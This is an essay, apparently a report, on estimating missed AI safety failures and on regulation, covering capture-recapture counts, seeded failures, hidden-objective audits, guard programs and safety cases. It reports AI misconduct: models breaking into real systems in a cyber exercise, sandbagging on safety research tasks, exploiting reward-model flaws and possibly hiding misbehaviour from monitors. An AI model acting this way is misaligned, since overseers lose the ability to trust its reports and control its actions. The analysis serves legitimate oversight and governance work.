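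Anthropic revised a past safety judgement without having observed any harm, and it was right to do so. Someone who discovers that their smoke alarm has had no battery for a year should conclude that their home was less safe than they thought, even though there was no fire. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks the gap very probably didn't increase real-world risk, but that finding it makes it more likely that there are other unknown gaps. The higher chance of other gaps would justify a less confident rating even if Sonnet 5 had missed nothing.

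But outsiders can't easily judge whether the rating moved by the right amount. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. A standard could make such ratings easier to check by requiring developers to list the safeguards each rating depends on and show that all of them were running during the period covered.

Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models that were not part of their work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks.

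### Estimating failures from two reviews

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back, and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many failures reviewers have missed.

Suppose two teams independently review the same logs. The first finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, of which five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about a quarter of all failures. If its 15 are a quarter of the total, there are 60:

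**Estimated total = first team's finds × second team's finds / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60**

Together, the teams have found 30 different failures out of an estimated 60, so about 30 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the number of failures found by both teams, five, could by chance have been three or eight, which would have given totals of 100 or 38. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 55, with a 95% interval from about 39 to 100.

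The method assumes that a failure found by one team is no easier than average for the other team to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose the logs contain 100 failures, 40 obvious and 60 subtle, and each team finds 60% of the obvious failures and 5% of the subtle ones. Each team will find about 27 failures, with 14 or 15 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 50, half the true number. A failure that neither team can see, perhaps because nobody gave them the transcript, has no effect on the estimate.

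The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the logs between them, because they will then find few of the same failures. But it is more often too low, because reviewers who read the same material with similar training usually miss the same kinds of failures.

Anthropic's July search found three break-ins, and its wider search found the same three and one more. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none are left to find. This estimate is unreliable because Anthropic ran both searches and designed the second after studying the results of the first. Both searches could have missed many of the same break-ins, and the second would still have found all three from the first.

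Two reviews are more likely to be independent if the reviewers look at different evidence. In July, Anthropic took its models' statements that they were in a simulation largely at face value, and later said this had been a mistake. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result from the incident without the surrounding context, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. One team could therefore read the model's explanations while another examined only what it did and what happened as a result.

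Outside reviewers also help. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If some of METR's reviewers searched those transcripts without knowing which cases Anthropic had found, the overlap between their list and Anthropic's would be much more informative.

### Estimating failures from planted ones

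Another method needs only one team. Someone plants known failures in the logs, and these seeded failures show how good the reviewers are at finding them. Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded failures, or 60%, and also find 12 real ones. If they catch real failures at the same rate, then:

**Estimated real failures = real failures found / share of seeded failures caught = 12 / 0.6 = 20**

About eight real failures would remain unseen. With only 50 seeded failures, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 72%. That uncertainty alone means the total number of real failures could be from 17 to 26.

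Seeding is particularly useful when reviewers find no real failures, because without it nobody could estimate how many they might have missed. If the same reviewers had found none, the logs would probably contain no more than three, since the chance of missing four in a row at this catch rate is only 2.6%.

The estimate is too low when real failures are harder to find than seeded ones, which they often are. People can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and they tend to plant clear examples. If reviewers find 12 real failures and catch 60% of the seeded ones, the estimate is 20 real failures in total, but if they catch only 20% of real failures, the true total is 60. The error is likely to be worst when the same people write the seeded failures and the instructions for finding them, because anything they overlook will be missing from both.

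Real failures that an earlier search missed make good test cases. Anthropic could test each new search on the January break-in and on versions of it in which the target, the model's explanation or the method of attack is different. An outside group could add cases that Anthropic's staff haven't seen.

The test also has to cover the whole process, because failures can be lost at every stage. If a first scan catches 90% of failures, a second filter keeps half of those, and human reviewers confirm 80% of what remains, the company will record only 36% of failures. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to Mowshowitz, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Some of Anthropic's human reviewers also dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments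 stayed in use longer than they should have. A seeded failure should therefore count as caught only if someone records it as a failure.

### Searching for a planted objective

A learned objective can be harder to find than a logged action, because it may affect a model's behaviour only in certain situations. Researchers have planted such an objective in a model to test whether auditors could find it.

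In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. They first taught it about a list of fictional flaws in these graders, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited others on the list.

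Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The result suggests that auditors need more access than ordinary customers have. It doesn't show how much more, since there were only four teams and their skills may have differed. The training data also contained documents that described the fictional flaws. When a model picks up a bad objective by accident, its training data may contain no such documents.

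*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that it did not disclose when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools for auditing the models. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of prompts. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because access to a model's internals helps only auditors who can make good use of it. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, so a success rate from one set of planted behaviours may not apply to another, let alone to behaviour that nobody planted.

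Audits of ordinary models have missed real problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and mainly questioned how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour they had missed. When METR wrote that review in February, nobody knew that an early version of the same model had broken into an outside organisation a few weeks earlier.

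### Planting errors in ordinary work

Most of the people who could notice an AI system's failures are professionals checking its work, such as doctors reviewing a draft prescription or lawyers reviewing a summary, rather than auditors. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that this human oversight may exist only in name if the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge the system.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers notice errors by planting some in real work, which engineers call fault injection. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could put a wrong dose into one in every 500 prescriptions drafted by an AI system, as long as someone other than the reviewer removed the error before it reached a patient.

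The hospital would have to keep planting errors to measure what share staff catch, because people's attention changes as they get used to a system. Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors a month and staff catch 60% of them, so they record 12. A year later, staff trust it more and catch only 40%, so they record eight. The assistant appears to have improved by a third, although it makes as many errors as before. If the hospital measured the catch rate both times, it can divide 12 by 0.6 and eight by 0.4 to estimate the total, which is 20 in each case.

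Planting errors takes staff time, and some people will resent being tested. People may also check more carefully if they know some errors are deliberate. That benefits patients, but only while the programme continues, so a catch rate measured during a short trial will probably be higher than the usual one.

Automatic safeguards need the same kind of test. Anthropic could have sent every platform a daily harmless message that its weapons filter was supposed to block. It could then have discovered the contractor gap within a day instead of after many months. But its February report had overlooked the platforms with the gap, and the people running the daily test might have overlooked them too. The list of places to test should therefore come from records of where the models are running, such as the company's computing bills, rather than from the safety team's idea of where the risks are.

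## Rules on design and management in place of outcomes

A regulator can write a rule about how developers design and manage AI systems, and check that they follow it, without knowing how often the systems fail. For example, a rule that makes developers send a daily test message to every weapons filter works even if nobody has ever misused a model. Food and chemical regulators have relied on similar rules for decades, and most new rules for advanced AI take the same approach.

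### Matching the rule to the problem

Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a regulator should require a result, a design or a way of working depends on how easily it can measure results and how similar the regulated firms are. Firms count as similar only if their technology also changes little over time, because a design that suits every factory today may no longer suit them in five years.

If results are cheap to measure, the regulator can require a result and let each firm find the cheapest way to achieve it. The regulator can work out a good design once and require it everywhere if the firms are alike.

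| | Results cheap to measure | Results costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms alike, technology stable | Require a result or a design | Require a design |
| Firms varied or changing | Require a result | Require a way of working |

Management-based rules suit meat and poultry plants. Laboratory tests for bacteria take time, so plants sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a batch, so a few clean samples are weak evidence that the whole batch is safe. The Department of Agriculture couldn't design one safe process for every plant, because its rules cover everything from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza. The people who run a production line know where it tends to go wrong, and a management-based rule makes them use that knowledge.

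Firms that write their own safety plans need a reason to plan well and to follow their plans. A food company that makes its customers ill will lose them, so it has its own reasons to carry out some of what it plans. Coglianese and Lazer think a duty to plan may be enough where a firm's interests largely coincide with the public's. Where safety costs the firm more than it saves, the regulator has to check both the plan and what the firm does, because firms will write plans that cost little to follow if it checks only whether they follow them, and will fail to carry out good plans if it checks only the plans.

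### Where AI developers fit

Advanced AI mostly falls into the same category as meat processing. Its worst failures are rare, delayed or hidden, so outcomes are hard to measure. The companies that train the largest models are more alike than food plants are, but their technology changes within months. The businesses that deploy those models vary greatly.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that different parts of a problem can call for different rules, so a regulator doesn't have to treat AI as a single problem. If an assistant books hospital appointments, the hospital can easily count the bookings with wrong dates, so a standard can set a maximum error rate. Sandboxes change slowly, so a standard can require a particular design, such as one with no connection to the live internet. A management-based rule suits a problem like evaluation awareness, because nobody can yet measure it reliably or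 name a design that prevents it.

Another advantage is that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a government could study every plan closely if it could hire people who understood them. By contrast, the US workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Funding also matters. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the US regulator, which has less funding, reviews them later.

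### Effects on pollution, food and chemicals

The best evidence on whether planning rules work comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them, though Massachusetts did not require factories to carry out their plans. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those under such laws with the rest. The factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that these factories cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable ones.

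*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which covers a broader range of state pollution-prevention programmes, estimates that they reduced releases by about 12%. The reduction was 24% in states that adopted a programme early and 5% in those that adopted one late. The early states may have had more committed regulators, or factories whose releases were easier to reduce.

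The results also depended on which projects the factories chose. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) found that the average project to cut waste at its source reduced releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the year the factory carried it out, but that better inventory control had no detectable effect. A factory could therefore carry out its whole plan without detectably reducing its releases. Releases keep falling only if the planning rule keeps producing new projects that work.

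These estimates all rely on factories' own reports. Closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A planning rule might lead managers to measure their waste more carefully and report more of it, so the true improvement would be larger than estimated. It might also give them a reason to report less than they release.

The evidence on food is weaker. After the Department of Agriculture made hazard plans compulsory, it found Salmonella 10% to 60% less often than before, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures cover only the first few years and have no comparison group. The department introduced limits on Salmonella and E. coli alongside the plans, so the limits may explain some of the improvement.

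The other figures that supporters of management-based rules cite have similar problems. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal rule requiring companies to plan against chemical accidents dates from 1992, halfway through that period. Massachusetts credits its planning law with at least part of an 87% reduction in toxic emissions, but many of its New England neighbours also beat the national average without a comparable law.

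Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of management-based strategies range from clearly positive to nonexistent. They recommend using these strategies more often, but not as the main way to protect the environment. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since even a 12% reduction in serious failures would be worth having, but a planning rule alone is unlikely to make a dangerous system safe.

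### Compliance on paper

Many firms treated the hazard plans as paperwork. When officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44 of them. Forty-two plants had not fully analysed their hazards. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical, but it seems unlikely that the rest were in good order.

The department had inspectors in every plant, but few of them knew enough microbiology to judge whether a plant's plan was any good, so they could judge only whether staff followed it. Officials at the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan. A plant that changed its process could therefore wait years for anyone to examine the new one, and AI developers change their systems much faster than that.

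Seafood inspectors had even less evidence to work with. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that didn't comply.

More inspectors could fix some of this, but firms would still know things about their hazards that an inspector doesn't. The rule's main advantage is that it uses this knowledge by asking firms to find their own hazards. But a firm can also leave an expensive hazard out of its plan, and the inspector probably won't notice. An AI developer that suspected its model of hiding misbehaviour from monitors could leave that suspicion out of its plan in the same way.

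This can happen even if a firm isn't dishonest. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while the industry went through its formal compliance procedures.

Salmonella became less common even though many plants had incomplete plans. Writing even a poor plan may have helped, because it makes someone walk along the production line and look. Or the limits on bacteria may have caused most of the decline. The available figures don't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to combine a planning rule with at least one measured result.

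### Guarding a component that nobody understands

A design rule depends less on a developer's honesty, because an inspector can examine the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for keeping AI components behind simpler ones that engineers can check thoroughly.

Because testing alone can't demonstrate a very low failure rate, engineers also rely on a detailed understanding of how a system works. Nobody has that understanding of a trained neural network, because developers produce its behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of examples. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assume that the AI will sometimes fail, and look for ways to stop its errors from causing harm. Engineers have long treated off-the-shelf software of unknown quality in much the same way.

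Suppose an AI system decides how much insulin a pump should give a patient. A short conventional program sits between the AI and the pump. It blocks any dose that would exceed a fixed hourly limit, and stops the pump and sounds an alarm if the patient's blood sugar is low. Engineers can examine every path through this program, which they couldn't do for the AI, so they can be confident that the patient won't get more than the limit, however badly the AI behaves.

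The guard makes a dangerous overdose unlikely, but the AI can still choose a dose under the limit that is wrong for the patient. The guard also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping can be that state for a train with a fault, but not for an aircraft in flight.

Many guards also have to interpret their surroundings, which usually requires AI. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. A simple program can calculate this distance and apply the brakes in time, but only if the AI that interprets the camera images detects a lorry ahead.

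Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in that AI, such as adding a different kind of sensor or restricting the car to narrowly defined conditions. They also suggest guarding each AI component with a simpler one until the last guard is conventional software. They acknowledge that engineers will often also have to work on the reliability of the AI itself.

A standard can require more of safeguards on an agent's actions than of safeguards on a chatbot's answers, because safeguards on actions can be much simpler. A safeguard that decides whether an answer is dangerous has to understand language, so it will normally be another AI model. A safeguard on actions can check that an email is going to an approved address, or that a payment is below $100, without understanding the reason for the action.

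### Two layers and a shared cause

Adding a second guard seems to give an enormous improvement. If each guard misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million:

**P(both miss) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000**

But the two guards may have a weakness in common. Suppose a share β of each guard's misses comes from a cause that defeats both at once, and the rest are independent. If p is the rate at which each guard misses, then approximately:

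**P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

| Share of misses with a common cause | Dangerous actions that get past both guards |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. A third guard with the same weakness would only reduce the failure rate from one in 9,900 to one in 10,000. The money for a third guard would be better spent on finding the common cause.

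AI safeguards can fail together for many reasons. Wording that deceives one monitor may also deceive another built on the same model. Safeguards can also depend on the same setting. Anthropic found that one setting had turned off both its weapons filters and the recording of flagged conversations. A standard that requires two layers of safeguards should therefore also require an account of what they share, including models, training data, settings and the people who can change them.

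Testers would struggle to confirm that two guards are independent. By the rule of three, they would need 3 million dangerous actions without a joint miss to show that the pair misses fewer than one in a million. They could instead test the second guard on 3,000 actions that got past the first. If the first guard misses about one in a thousand, though, collecting that many would still take about 3 million dangerous actions. Testers could construct such actions deliberately, but these might differ from the ones that occur in use.

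Extra layers also block more harmless actions. If each guard wrongly blocks 1% of them, a system with two guards will block almost 2%. The human reviewers behind the guards may get tired of false alarms and start to approve everything, which makes their review less reliable.

### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof could remove some of this uncertainty. Testers try a sample of inputs, but a formal proof covers every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the claim might be that no change smaller than ε to a particular photo of a pedestrian will change the label:

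**For every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε, label(x) = "pedestrian"**

Here x₀ is the original photo. If the proof is correct, nobody will ever find an exception within that set, however rare.

The number of cases makes exact checking difficult. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a simple linear formula that a computer can check easily. But a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Software can rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but the exact calculations Levy and Perl used to check their certification method still took hours on networks of about that size. Large language models are far bigger.

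Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each neuron instead of following every combination, but these ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose a neuron's value h lies between 0 and 1, and a later part of the network subtracts h from itself. The result is always zero, but a method that treats the two copies of h as independent will give a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate over many layers, and the final range can become too wide to prove anything.

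The other problem is that someone has to state the claim precisely, and a faster computer would not help with that. "Never give more than ten units an hour" is easy to express in mathematics, but nobody can write a formula that identifies every answer that would help someone build a weapon. Even the proof about the pedestrian covers only small changes to one photo, because there is no formula for what pedestrians look like.

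Some researchers hope to prove that a whole AI system is safe by combining a mathematical model of the world with a precise definition of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby considered these "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposals "speculative" in the June 2025 revision of their report. The model of the world would need checking too, because a valid proof based on a wrong model could fail to protect anyone.

For now, proof is more useful for the components around the AI. Engineers can prove that a short guard program never lets a dose exceed the limit. They can also ask an AI for work that is easy to check. If it writes a school timetable, a simple program can confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once. If it writes software and a formal proof that the software meets its specification, a small proof checker can verify the proof, so no one has to trust the AI. People still have to check that the specification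 describes what they want.

### The rules AI developers now face

Most of the rules for advanced AI concern management. They leave developers to choose many of their own tests and safeguards.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | A risk framework, risk assessments and safeguards, and reports on models | The European Commission's AI Office |
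| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework that the developer must follow | The state, which can seek penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Adopted, with audits from 2028 | Safety audits | Auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard | A system for managing AI risks, with regular internal reviews | Private certification bodies |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside audit and board oversight | The company's own staff and board, and its auditor |

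OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European code and SB 53, so it shows what those two produce in practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For most of these risks, it describes tiers of increasing capability. OpenAI tests a model before releasing it, having chosen in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a new tier. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

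An inspector could check much of this. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and to record the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. An inspector could ask for the document, check its date, and see whether any of those conditions had since occurred. The inspector would find it much harder to show that the judgement itself was wrong. OpenAI's framework sets about the same threshold for severe harm as California does, but its section on accepting risk gives no maximum probability for such harm.

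Another problem with the tiers for loss of control is that a developer has to use tests to find out whether a model can evade tests. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection by a range of tests, including monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and says it has treated some models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if the developer has some reason to be suspicious.

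The Illinois audits could improve safety, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a developer's records with its published framework will repeat the mistake of the meat inspectors, who couldn't judge the plans. Checking that every safeguard was running could have revealed Anthropic's disabled filters months earlier.

Auditors also have to be willing to disappoint their clients. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors have a reason to be lenient if the firms they inspect choose and pay them. California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process to validate AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Validation may keep out incompetent auditors, but it won't remove the pressure to please clients unless someone other than the client chooses or pays the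 auditors.

ISO/IEC 42001 raises the same doubts as ISO 14001, its older counterpart for environmental management, which guarantees no particular level of performance. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing sites, some of which had adopted a formal environmental management system because their customers demanded it. Managers at those sites reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers at sites without a system, but the two groups' reports did not differ significantly in other areas. A certificate for AI management may similarly be useful evidence that a company is organised, but it doesn't establish that the company's models are safe.

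The White House accord is the weakest of the five as written. In the one-page document, six companies commit to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee this work. Crowell & Moring note that the accord doesn't call for immediate legislation, saying only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

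An earlier voluntary programme is a reason for some caution in crediting the accord with future improvements. In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency and the metal-finishing industry agreed on ambitious environmental goals, and about 300 firms joined. The firms reported large reductions since 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that many of these improvements came before the programme began and that the programme had a limited effect at best. Several companies that signed the accord also had safety teams long before they signed.

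A voluntary commitment can still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugboats didn't have one. Someone harmed by an AI system could use the accord or an ISO standard as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. A company that promised an outside audit and never arranged one would find it hard to defend itself against that evidence.

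### Whether anyone could show that these rules work

Nobody has shown that any of these five measures reduces harm. Most of them are new, but time alone won't produce that evidence. Bennear could study the planning laws because 14 states adopted them while others didn't, and because factories across the country reported their toxic releases in the same way. The few companies that develop the most advanced models sell them almost everywhere, so the rules of California, Illinois and Europe will often apply to the same company at once, which leaves no natural comparison group. Developers also don't report any common measure of harm.

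Seeded failures could be a partial substitute. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so developers could measure in 2027 what share of planted failures their staff catch. A rise in that share after the audits began would be some evidence that the audits had improved detection. The evidence would be stronger if an outside group planted the failures and the auditors didn't know which ones it had chosen. Developers might also improve for other reasons, so the comparison would still be much weaker than Bennear's.

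A regulator could also phase in a new audit across developers in random order. With six companies, the results would be too uncertain to detect a modest effect. They might still show whether auditors usually find serious gaps that the company had missed. If so, that would be a good reason to continue the audits.

### How safe is safe enough

A serious objection to all of these rules is that they never specify how safe a system has to be. A developer could identify its risks, hold every required meeting, pass its audit and then release a system that fails once in a hundred uses. For this reason, Levy and Perl want regulators to set a maximum failure probability. Without one, the developer decides how much risk other people should bear, and may never have to state the amount.

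The usual reply is that nobody could verify such a figure for the worst failures, because it would take far too many trials. A developer could claim to meet the limit by choosing favourable assumptions, and a regulator could not prove the claim wrong. An inspector can at least enforce a requirement for careful management.

This reply is convincing for catastrophic failures, but developers should still set limits on ordinary ones. For many AI systems, testers can run enough trials to check a limit of one failure in 10,000. If a hospital can count an AI assistant's dosing errors, a standard should state how many are acceptable.

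A target can be useful even if nobody can verify it directly. Suppose a developer aims for no more than one catastrophic action per million tasks, and its guard misses one dangerous action in 1,000. To meet the target, the AI must attempt such an action no more than once in 1,000 tasks, assuming the guard does no worse on the AI's real attempts. Testers can investigate both the attempt rate and that assumption. Without the target, nobody would know whether the guard was good enough or the system needed another safeguard.

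A standard could also set minimum performance levels for safeguards. For example, it might require staff to catch at least 95% of planted failures. They could demonstrate this at 95% confidence by catching 60 out of 60. The standard could also require the developer to publish the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Regulators couldn't verify that the developer had kept the risk below that figure, but the public could at least object to the figure.

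## Safety cases

A standard could also ask the developer to justify such a figure with a safety case, which is the engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car, healthcare and high-rise building industries have since adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

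UK safety regulators generally expect a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so an "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For the insulin pump described earlier, the claim might be that a patient never receives more than ten units an hour. The evidence might be a mathematical proof that the guard program blocks any dose that would exceed this limit. The argument is that every dose has to pass through the guard, so the limit holds whatever the AI requests. Writing this argument down lets a reviewer look for ways around the guard, such as a manual override.

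Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree.

A standard that requires a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the system is acceptably safe. The developer chooses the evidence, so the standard can cover designs its drafters didn't foresee. Because the standard doesn't depend on a record of failures, a regulator can refuse permission before anyone has been hurt. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

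This freedom lets a developer choose favourable evidence, so a standard has to specify who checks the case. In many industries, engineers start the case early and update it throughout the product's life, and an independent reviewer checks it before the regulator gives approval (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). The reviewer generally has to be more independent when the potential harm is greater.

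### Can the model help a novice?

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting. In other safety cases, the developer accepts that the model may be untrustworthy and argues that the restrictions around it would contain it.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot can't materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer first has to define "novice" and "materially help". A novice might be someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience. Material help might mean raising that person's chance of success more than five percentage points above what it would be with textbooks and a search engine. The table shows one way to build the safety case.

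| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| We know which steps stop novices today | Interviews with specialists, and studies of past attempts | Specialists haven't overlooked an easier route | Someone finds a route that avoids those steps |
| Our tests cover those steps | Outside specialists compare the tests with the list | Harmless practice tasks require the same skills | The model helps with a step that no test covers |
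| The model gives novices little help | A randomised trial of novices with and without the model | Volunteers try as hard as a real attacker would | Novices with the model do clearly better |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Tests with refusals removed, tools added and many attempts | Users won't find a much better method | A new prompt or tool sharply raises the scores |
| The model won't become more able after release | Limits on retraining and tools, with regular retests | Nobody steals the model's weights | A customer's retrained version passes tests that the original failed |

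The argument connecting these sub-claims is that certain steps stop novices today, the model doesn't get them past those steps, and so releasing it leaves them about as capable as they were. Without that argument, a low score on a biology test would prove very little. Feakins and colleagues found this kind of gap in a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. One of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

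The trial in the third row has to be large. Suppose five of 100 novices complete a practice task without the model and seven of 100 do so with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about five points worse to nine points better with the model, so the model could still be giving material help by the developer's definition. Even if the model gave no help, the developer would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point increase.

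The fourth row is usually the hardest to defend, because a failed test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough. A model that refuses every dangerous request will score zero, but the score doesn't show what happens when somebody gets past the refusal. Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. That would help an expert who can recognise the right answer more than a novice who can't, so the number of attempts testers count should depend on the claim.

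A model may also deliberately underperform, as GPT-6 Astra did on tasks framed as safety research. Testers can check for this by training the model briefly on correct answers to a few of the tasks. If its scores on the other tasks then rise sharply, it probably had the ability all along. A sharp rise would defeat the sub-claim, but a small rise wouldn't prove it, because the training might have been too brief or badly chosen.

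The safety case should record how many hours the testers spent, what tools they had and which methods they tried. It should also leave a margin in case better methods produce a higher score. If the developer would withhold a model that scored 20% and the testers' best attempt reached 18%, a slightly better prompt could change the decision.

### How confident to be

A defeater is a finding or doubt that undermines part of a safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a trial in which the model clearly helps novices. Others undermine the evidence, such as a concern that graders may have marked correct answers as wrong. Still others undermine the argument, such as a finding that the practice task needs different skills from the real one.

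Reviewers can record every defeater (a reason to doubt the safety case) they think of and the developer's answer to it. A case with 30 recorded defeaters, two of them unresolved, may deserve more trust than a case with none, because nobody may have looked for defeaters in the latter. A regulator could measure how well reviewers find flaws by planting some in a practice case and counting how many they find.

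Putting a number on the whole argument is much harder. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%:

**1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all sub-claims are true) ≤ P(the least certain sub-claim is true)**

The 95% figures are also judgements, and no calculation can include a doubt that nobody has thought of. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods could give implausible results and that proponents had mostly offered illustrative examples instead of testing whether the methods worked.

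Rough numbers can still show which doubts matter. The total risk includes the possibility that the argument is wrong:

**P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(unsound) × P(harm if unsound)**

Suppose a developer argues in a safety case that the chance of a catastrophe in a year is one in a million, and reviewers are 99% confident that the argument is sound. Suppose also that the chance is one in 1,000 if the argument is unsound. The total chance is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound. Lowering the one-in-a-million estimate would barely reduce the total, so the developer would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

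A regulator can also decide without an overall number. It could refuse approval while any serious defeater is unanswered, and require a named person, called the risk owner, to accept responsibility for the remaining risks.

### When to reopen the case

A safety case covers one version of a system in one kind of use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which might need limits on its force in a care home but an off switch for maintenance staff in a factory. They have found it difficult to analyse even an electric car motor separately from its use, because a carmaker might fit one to each wheel or one to a whole axle. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

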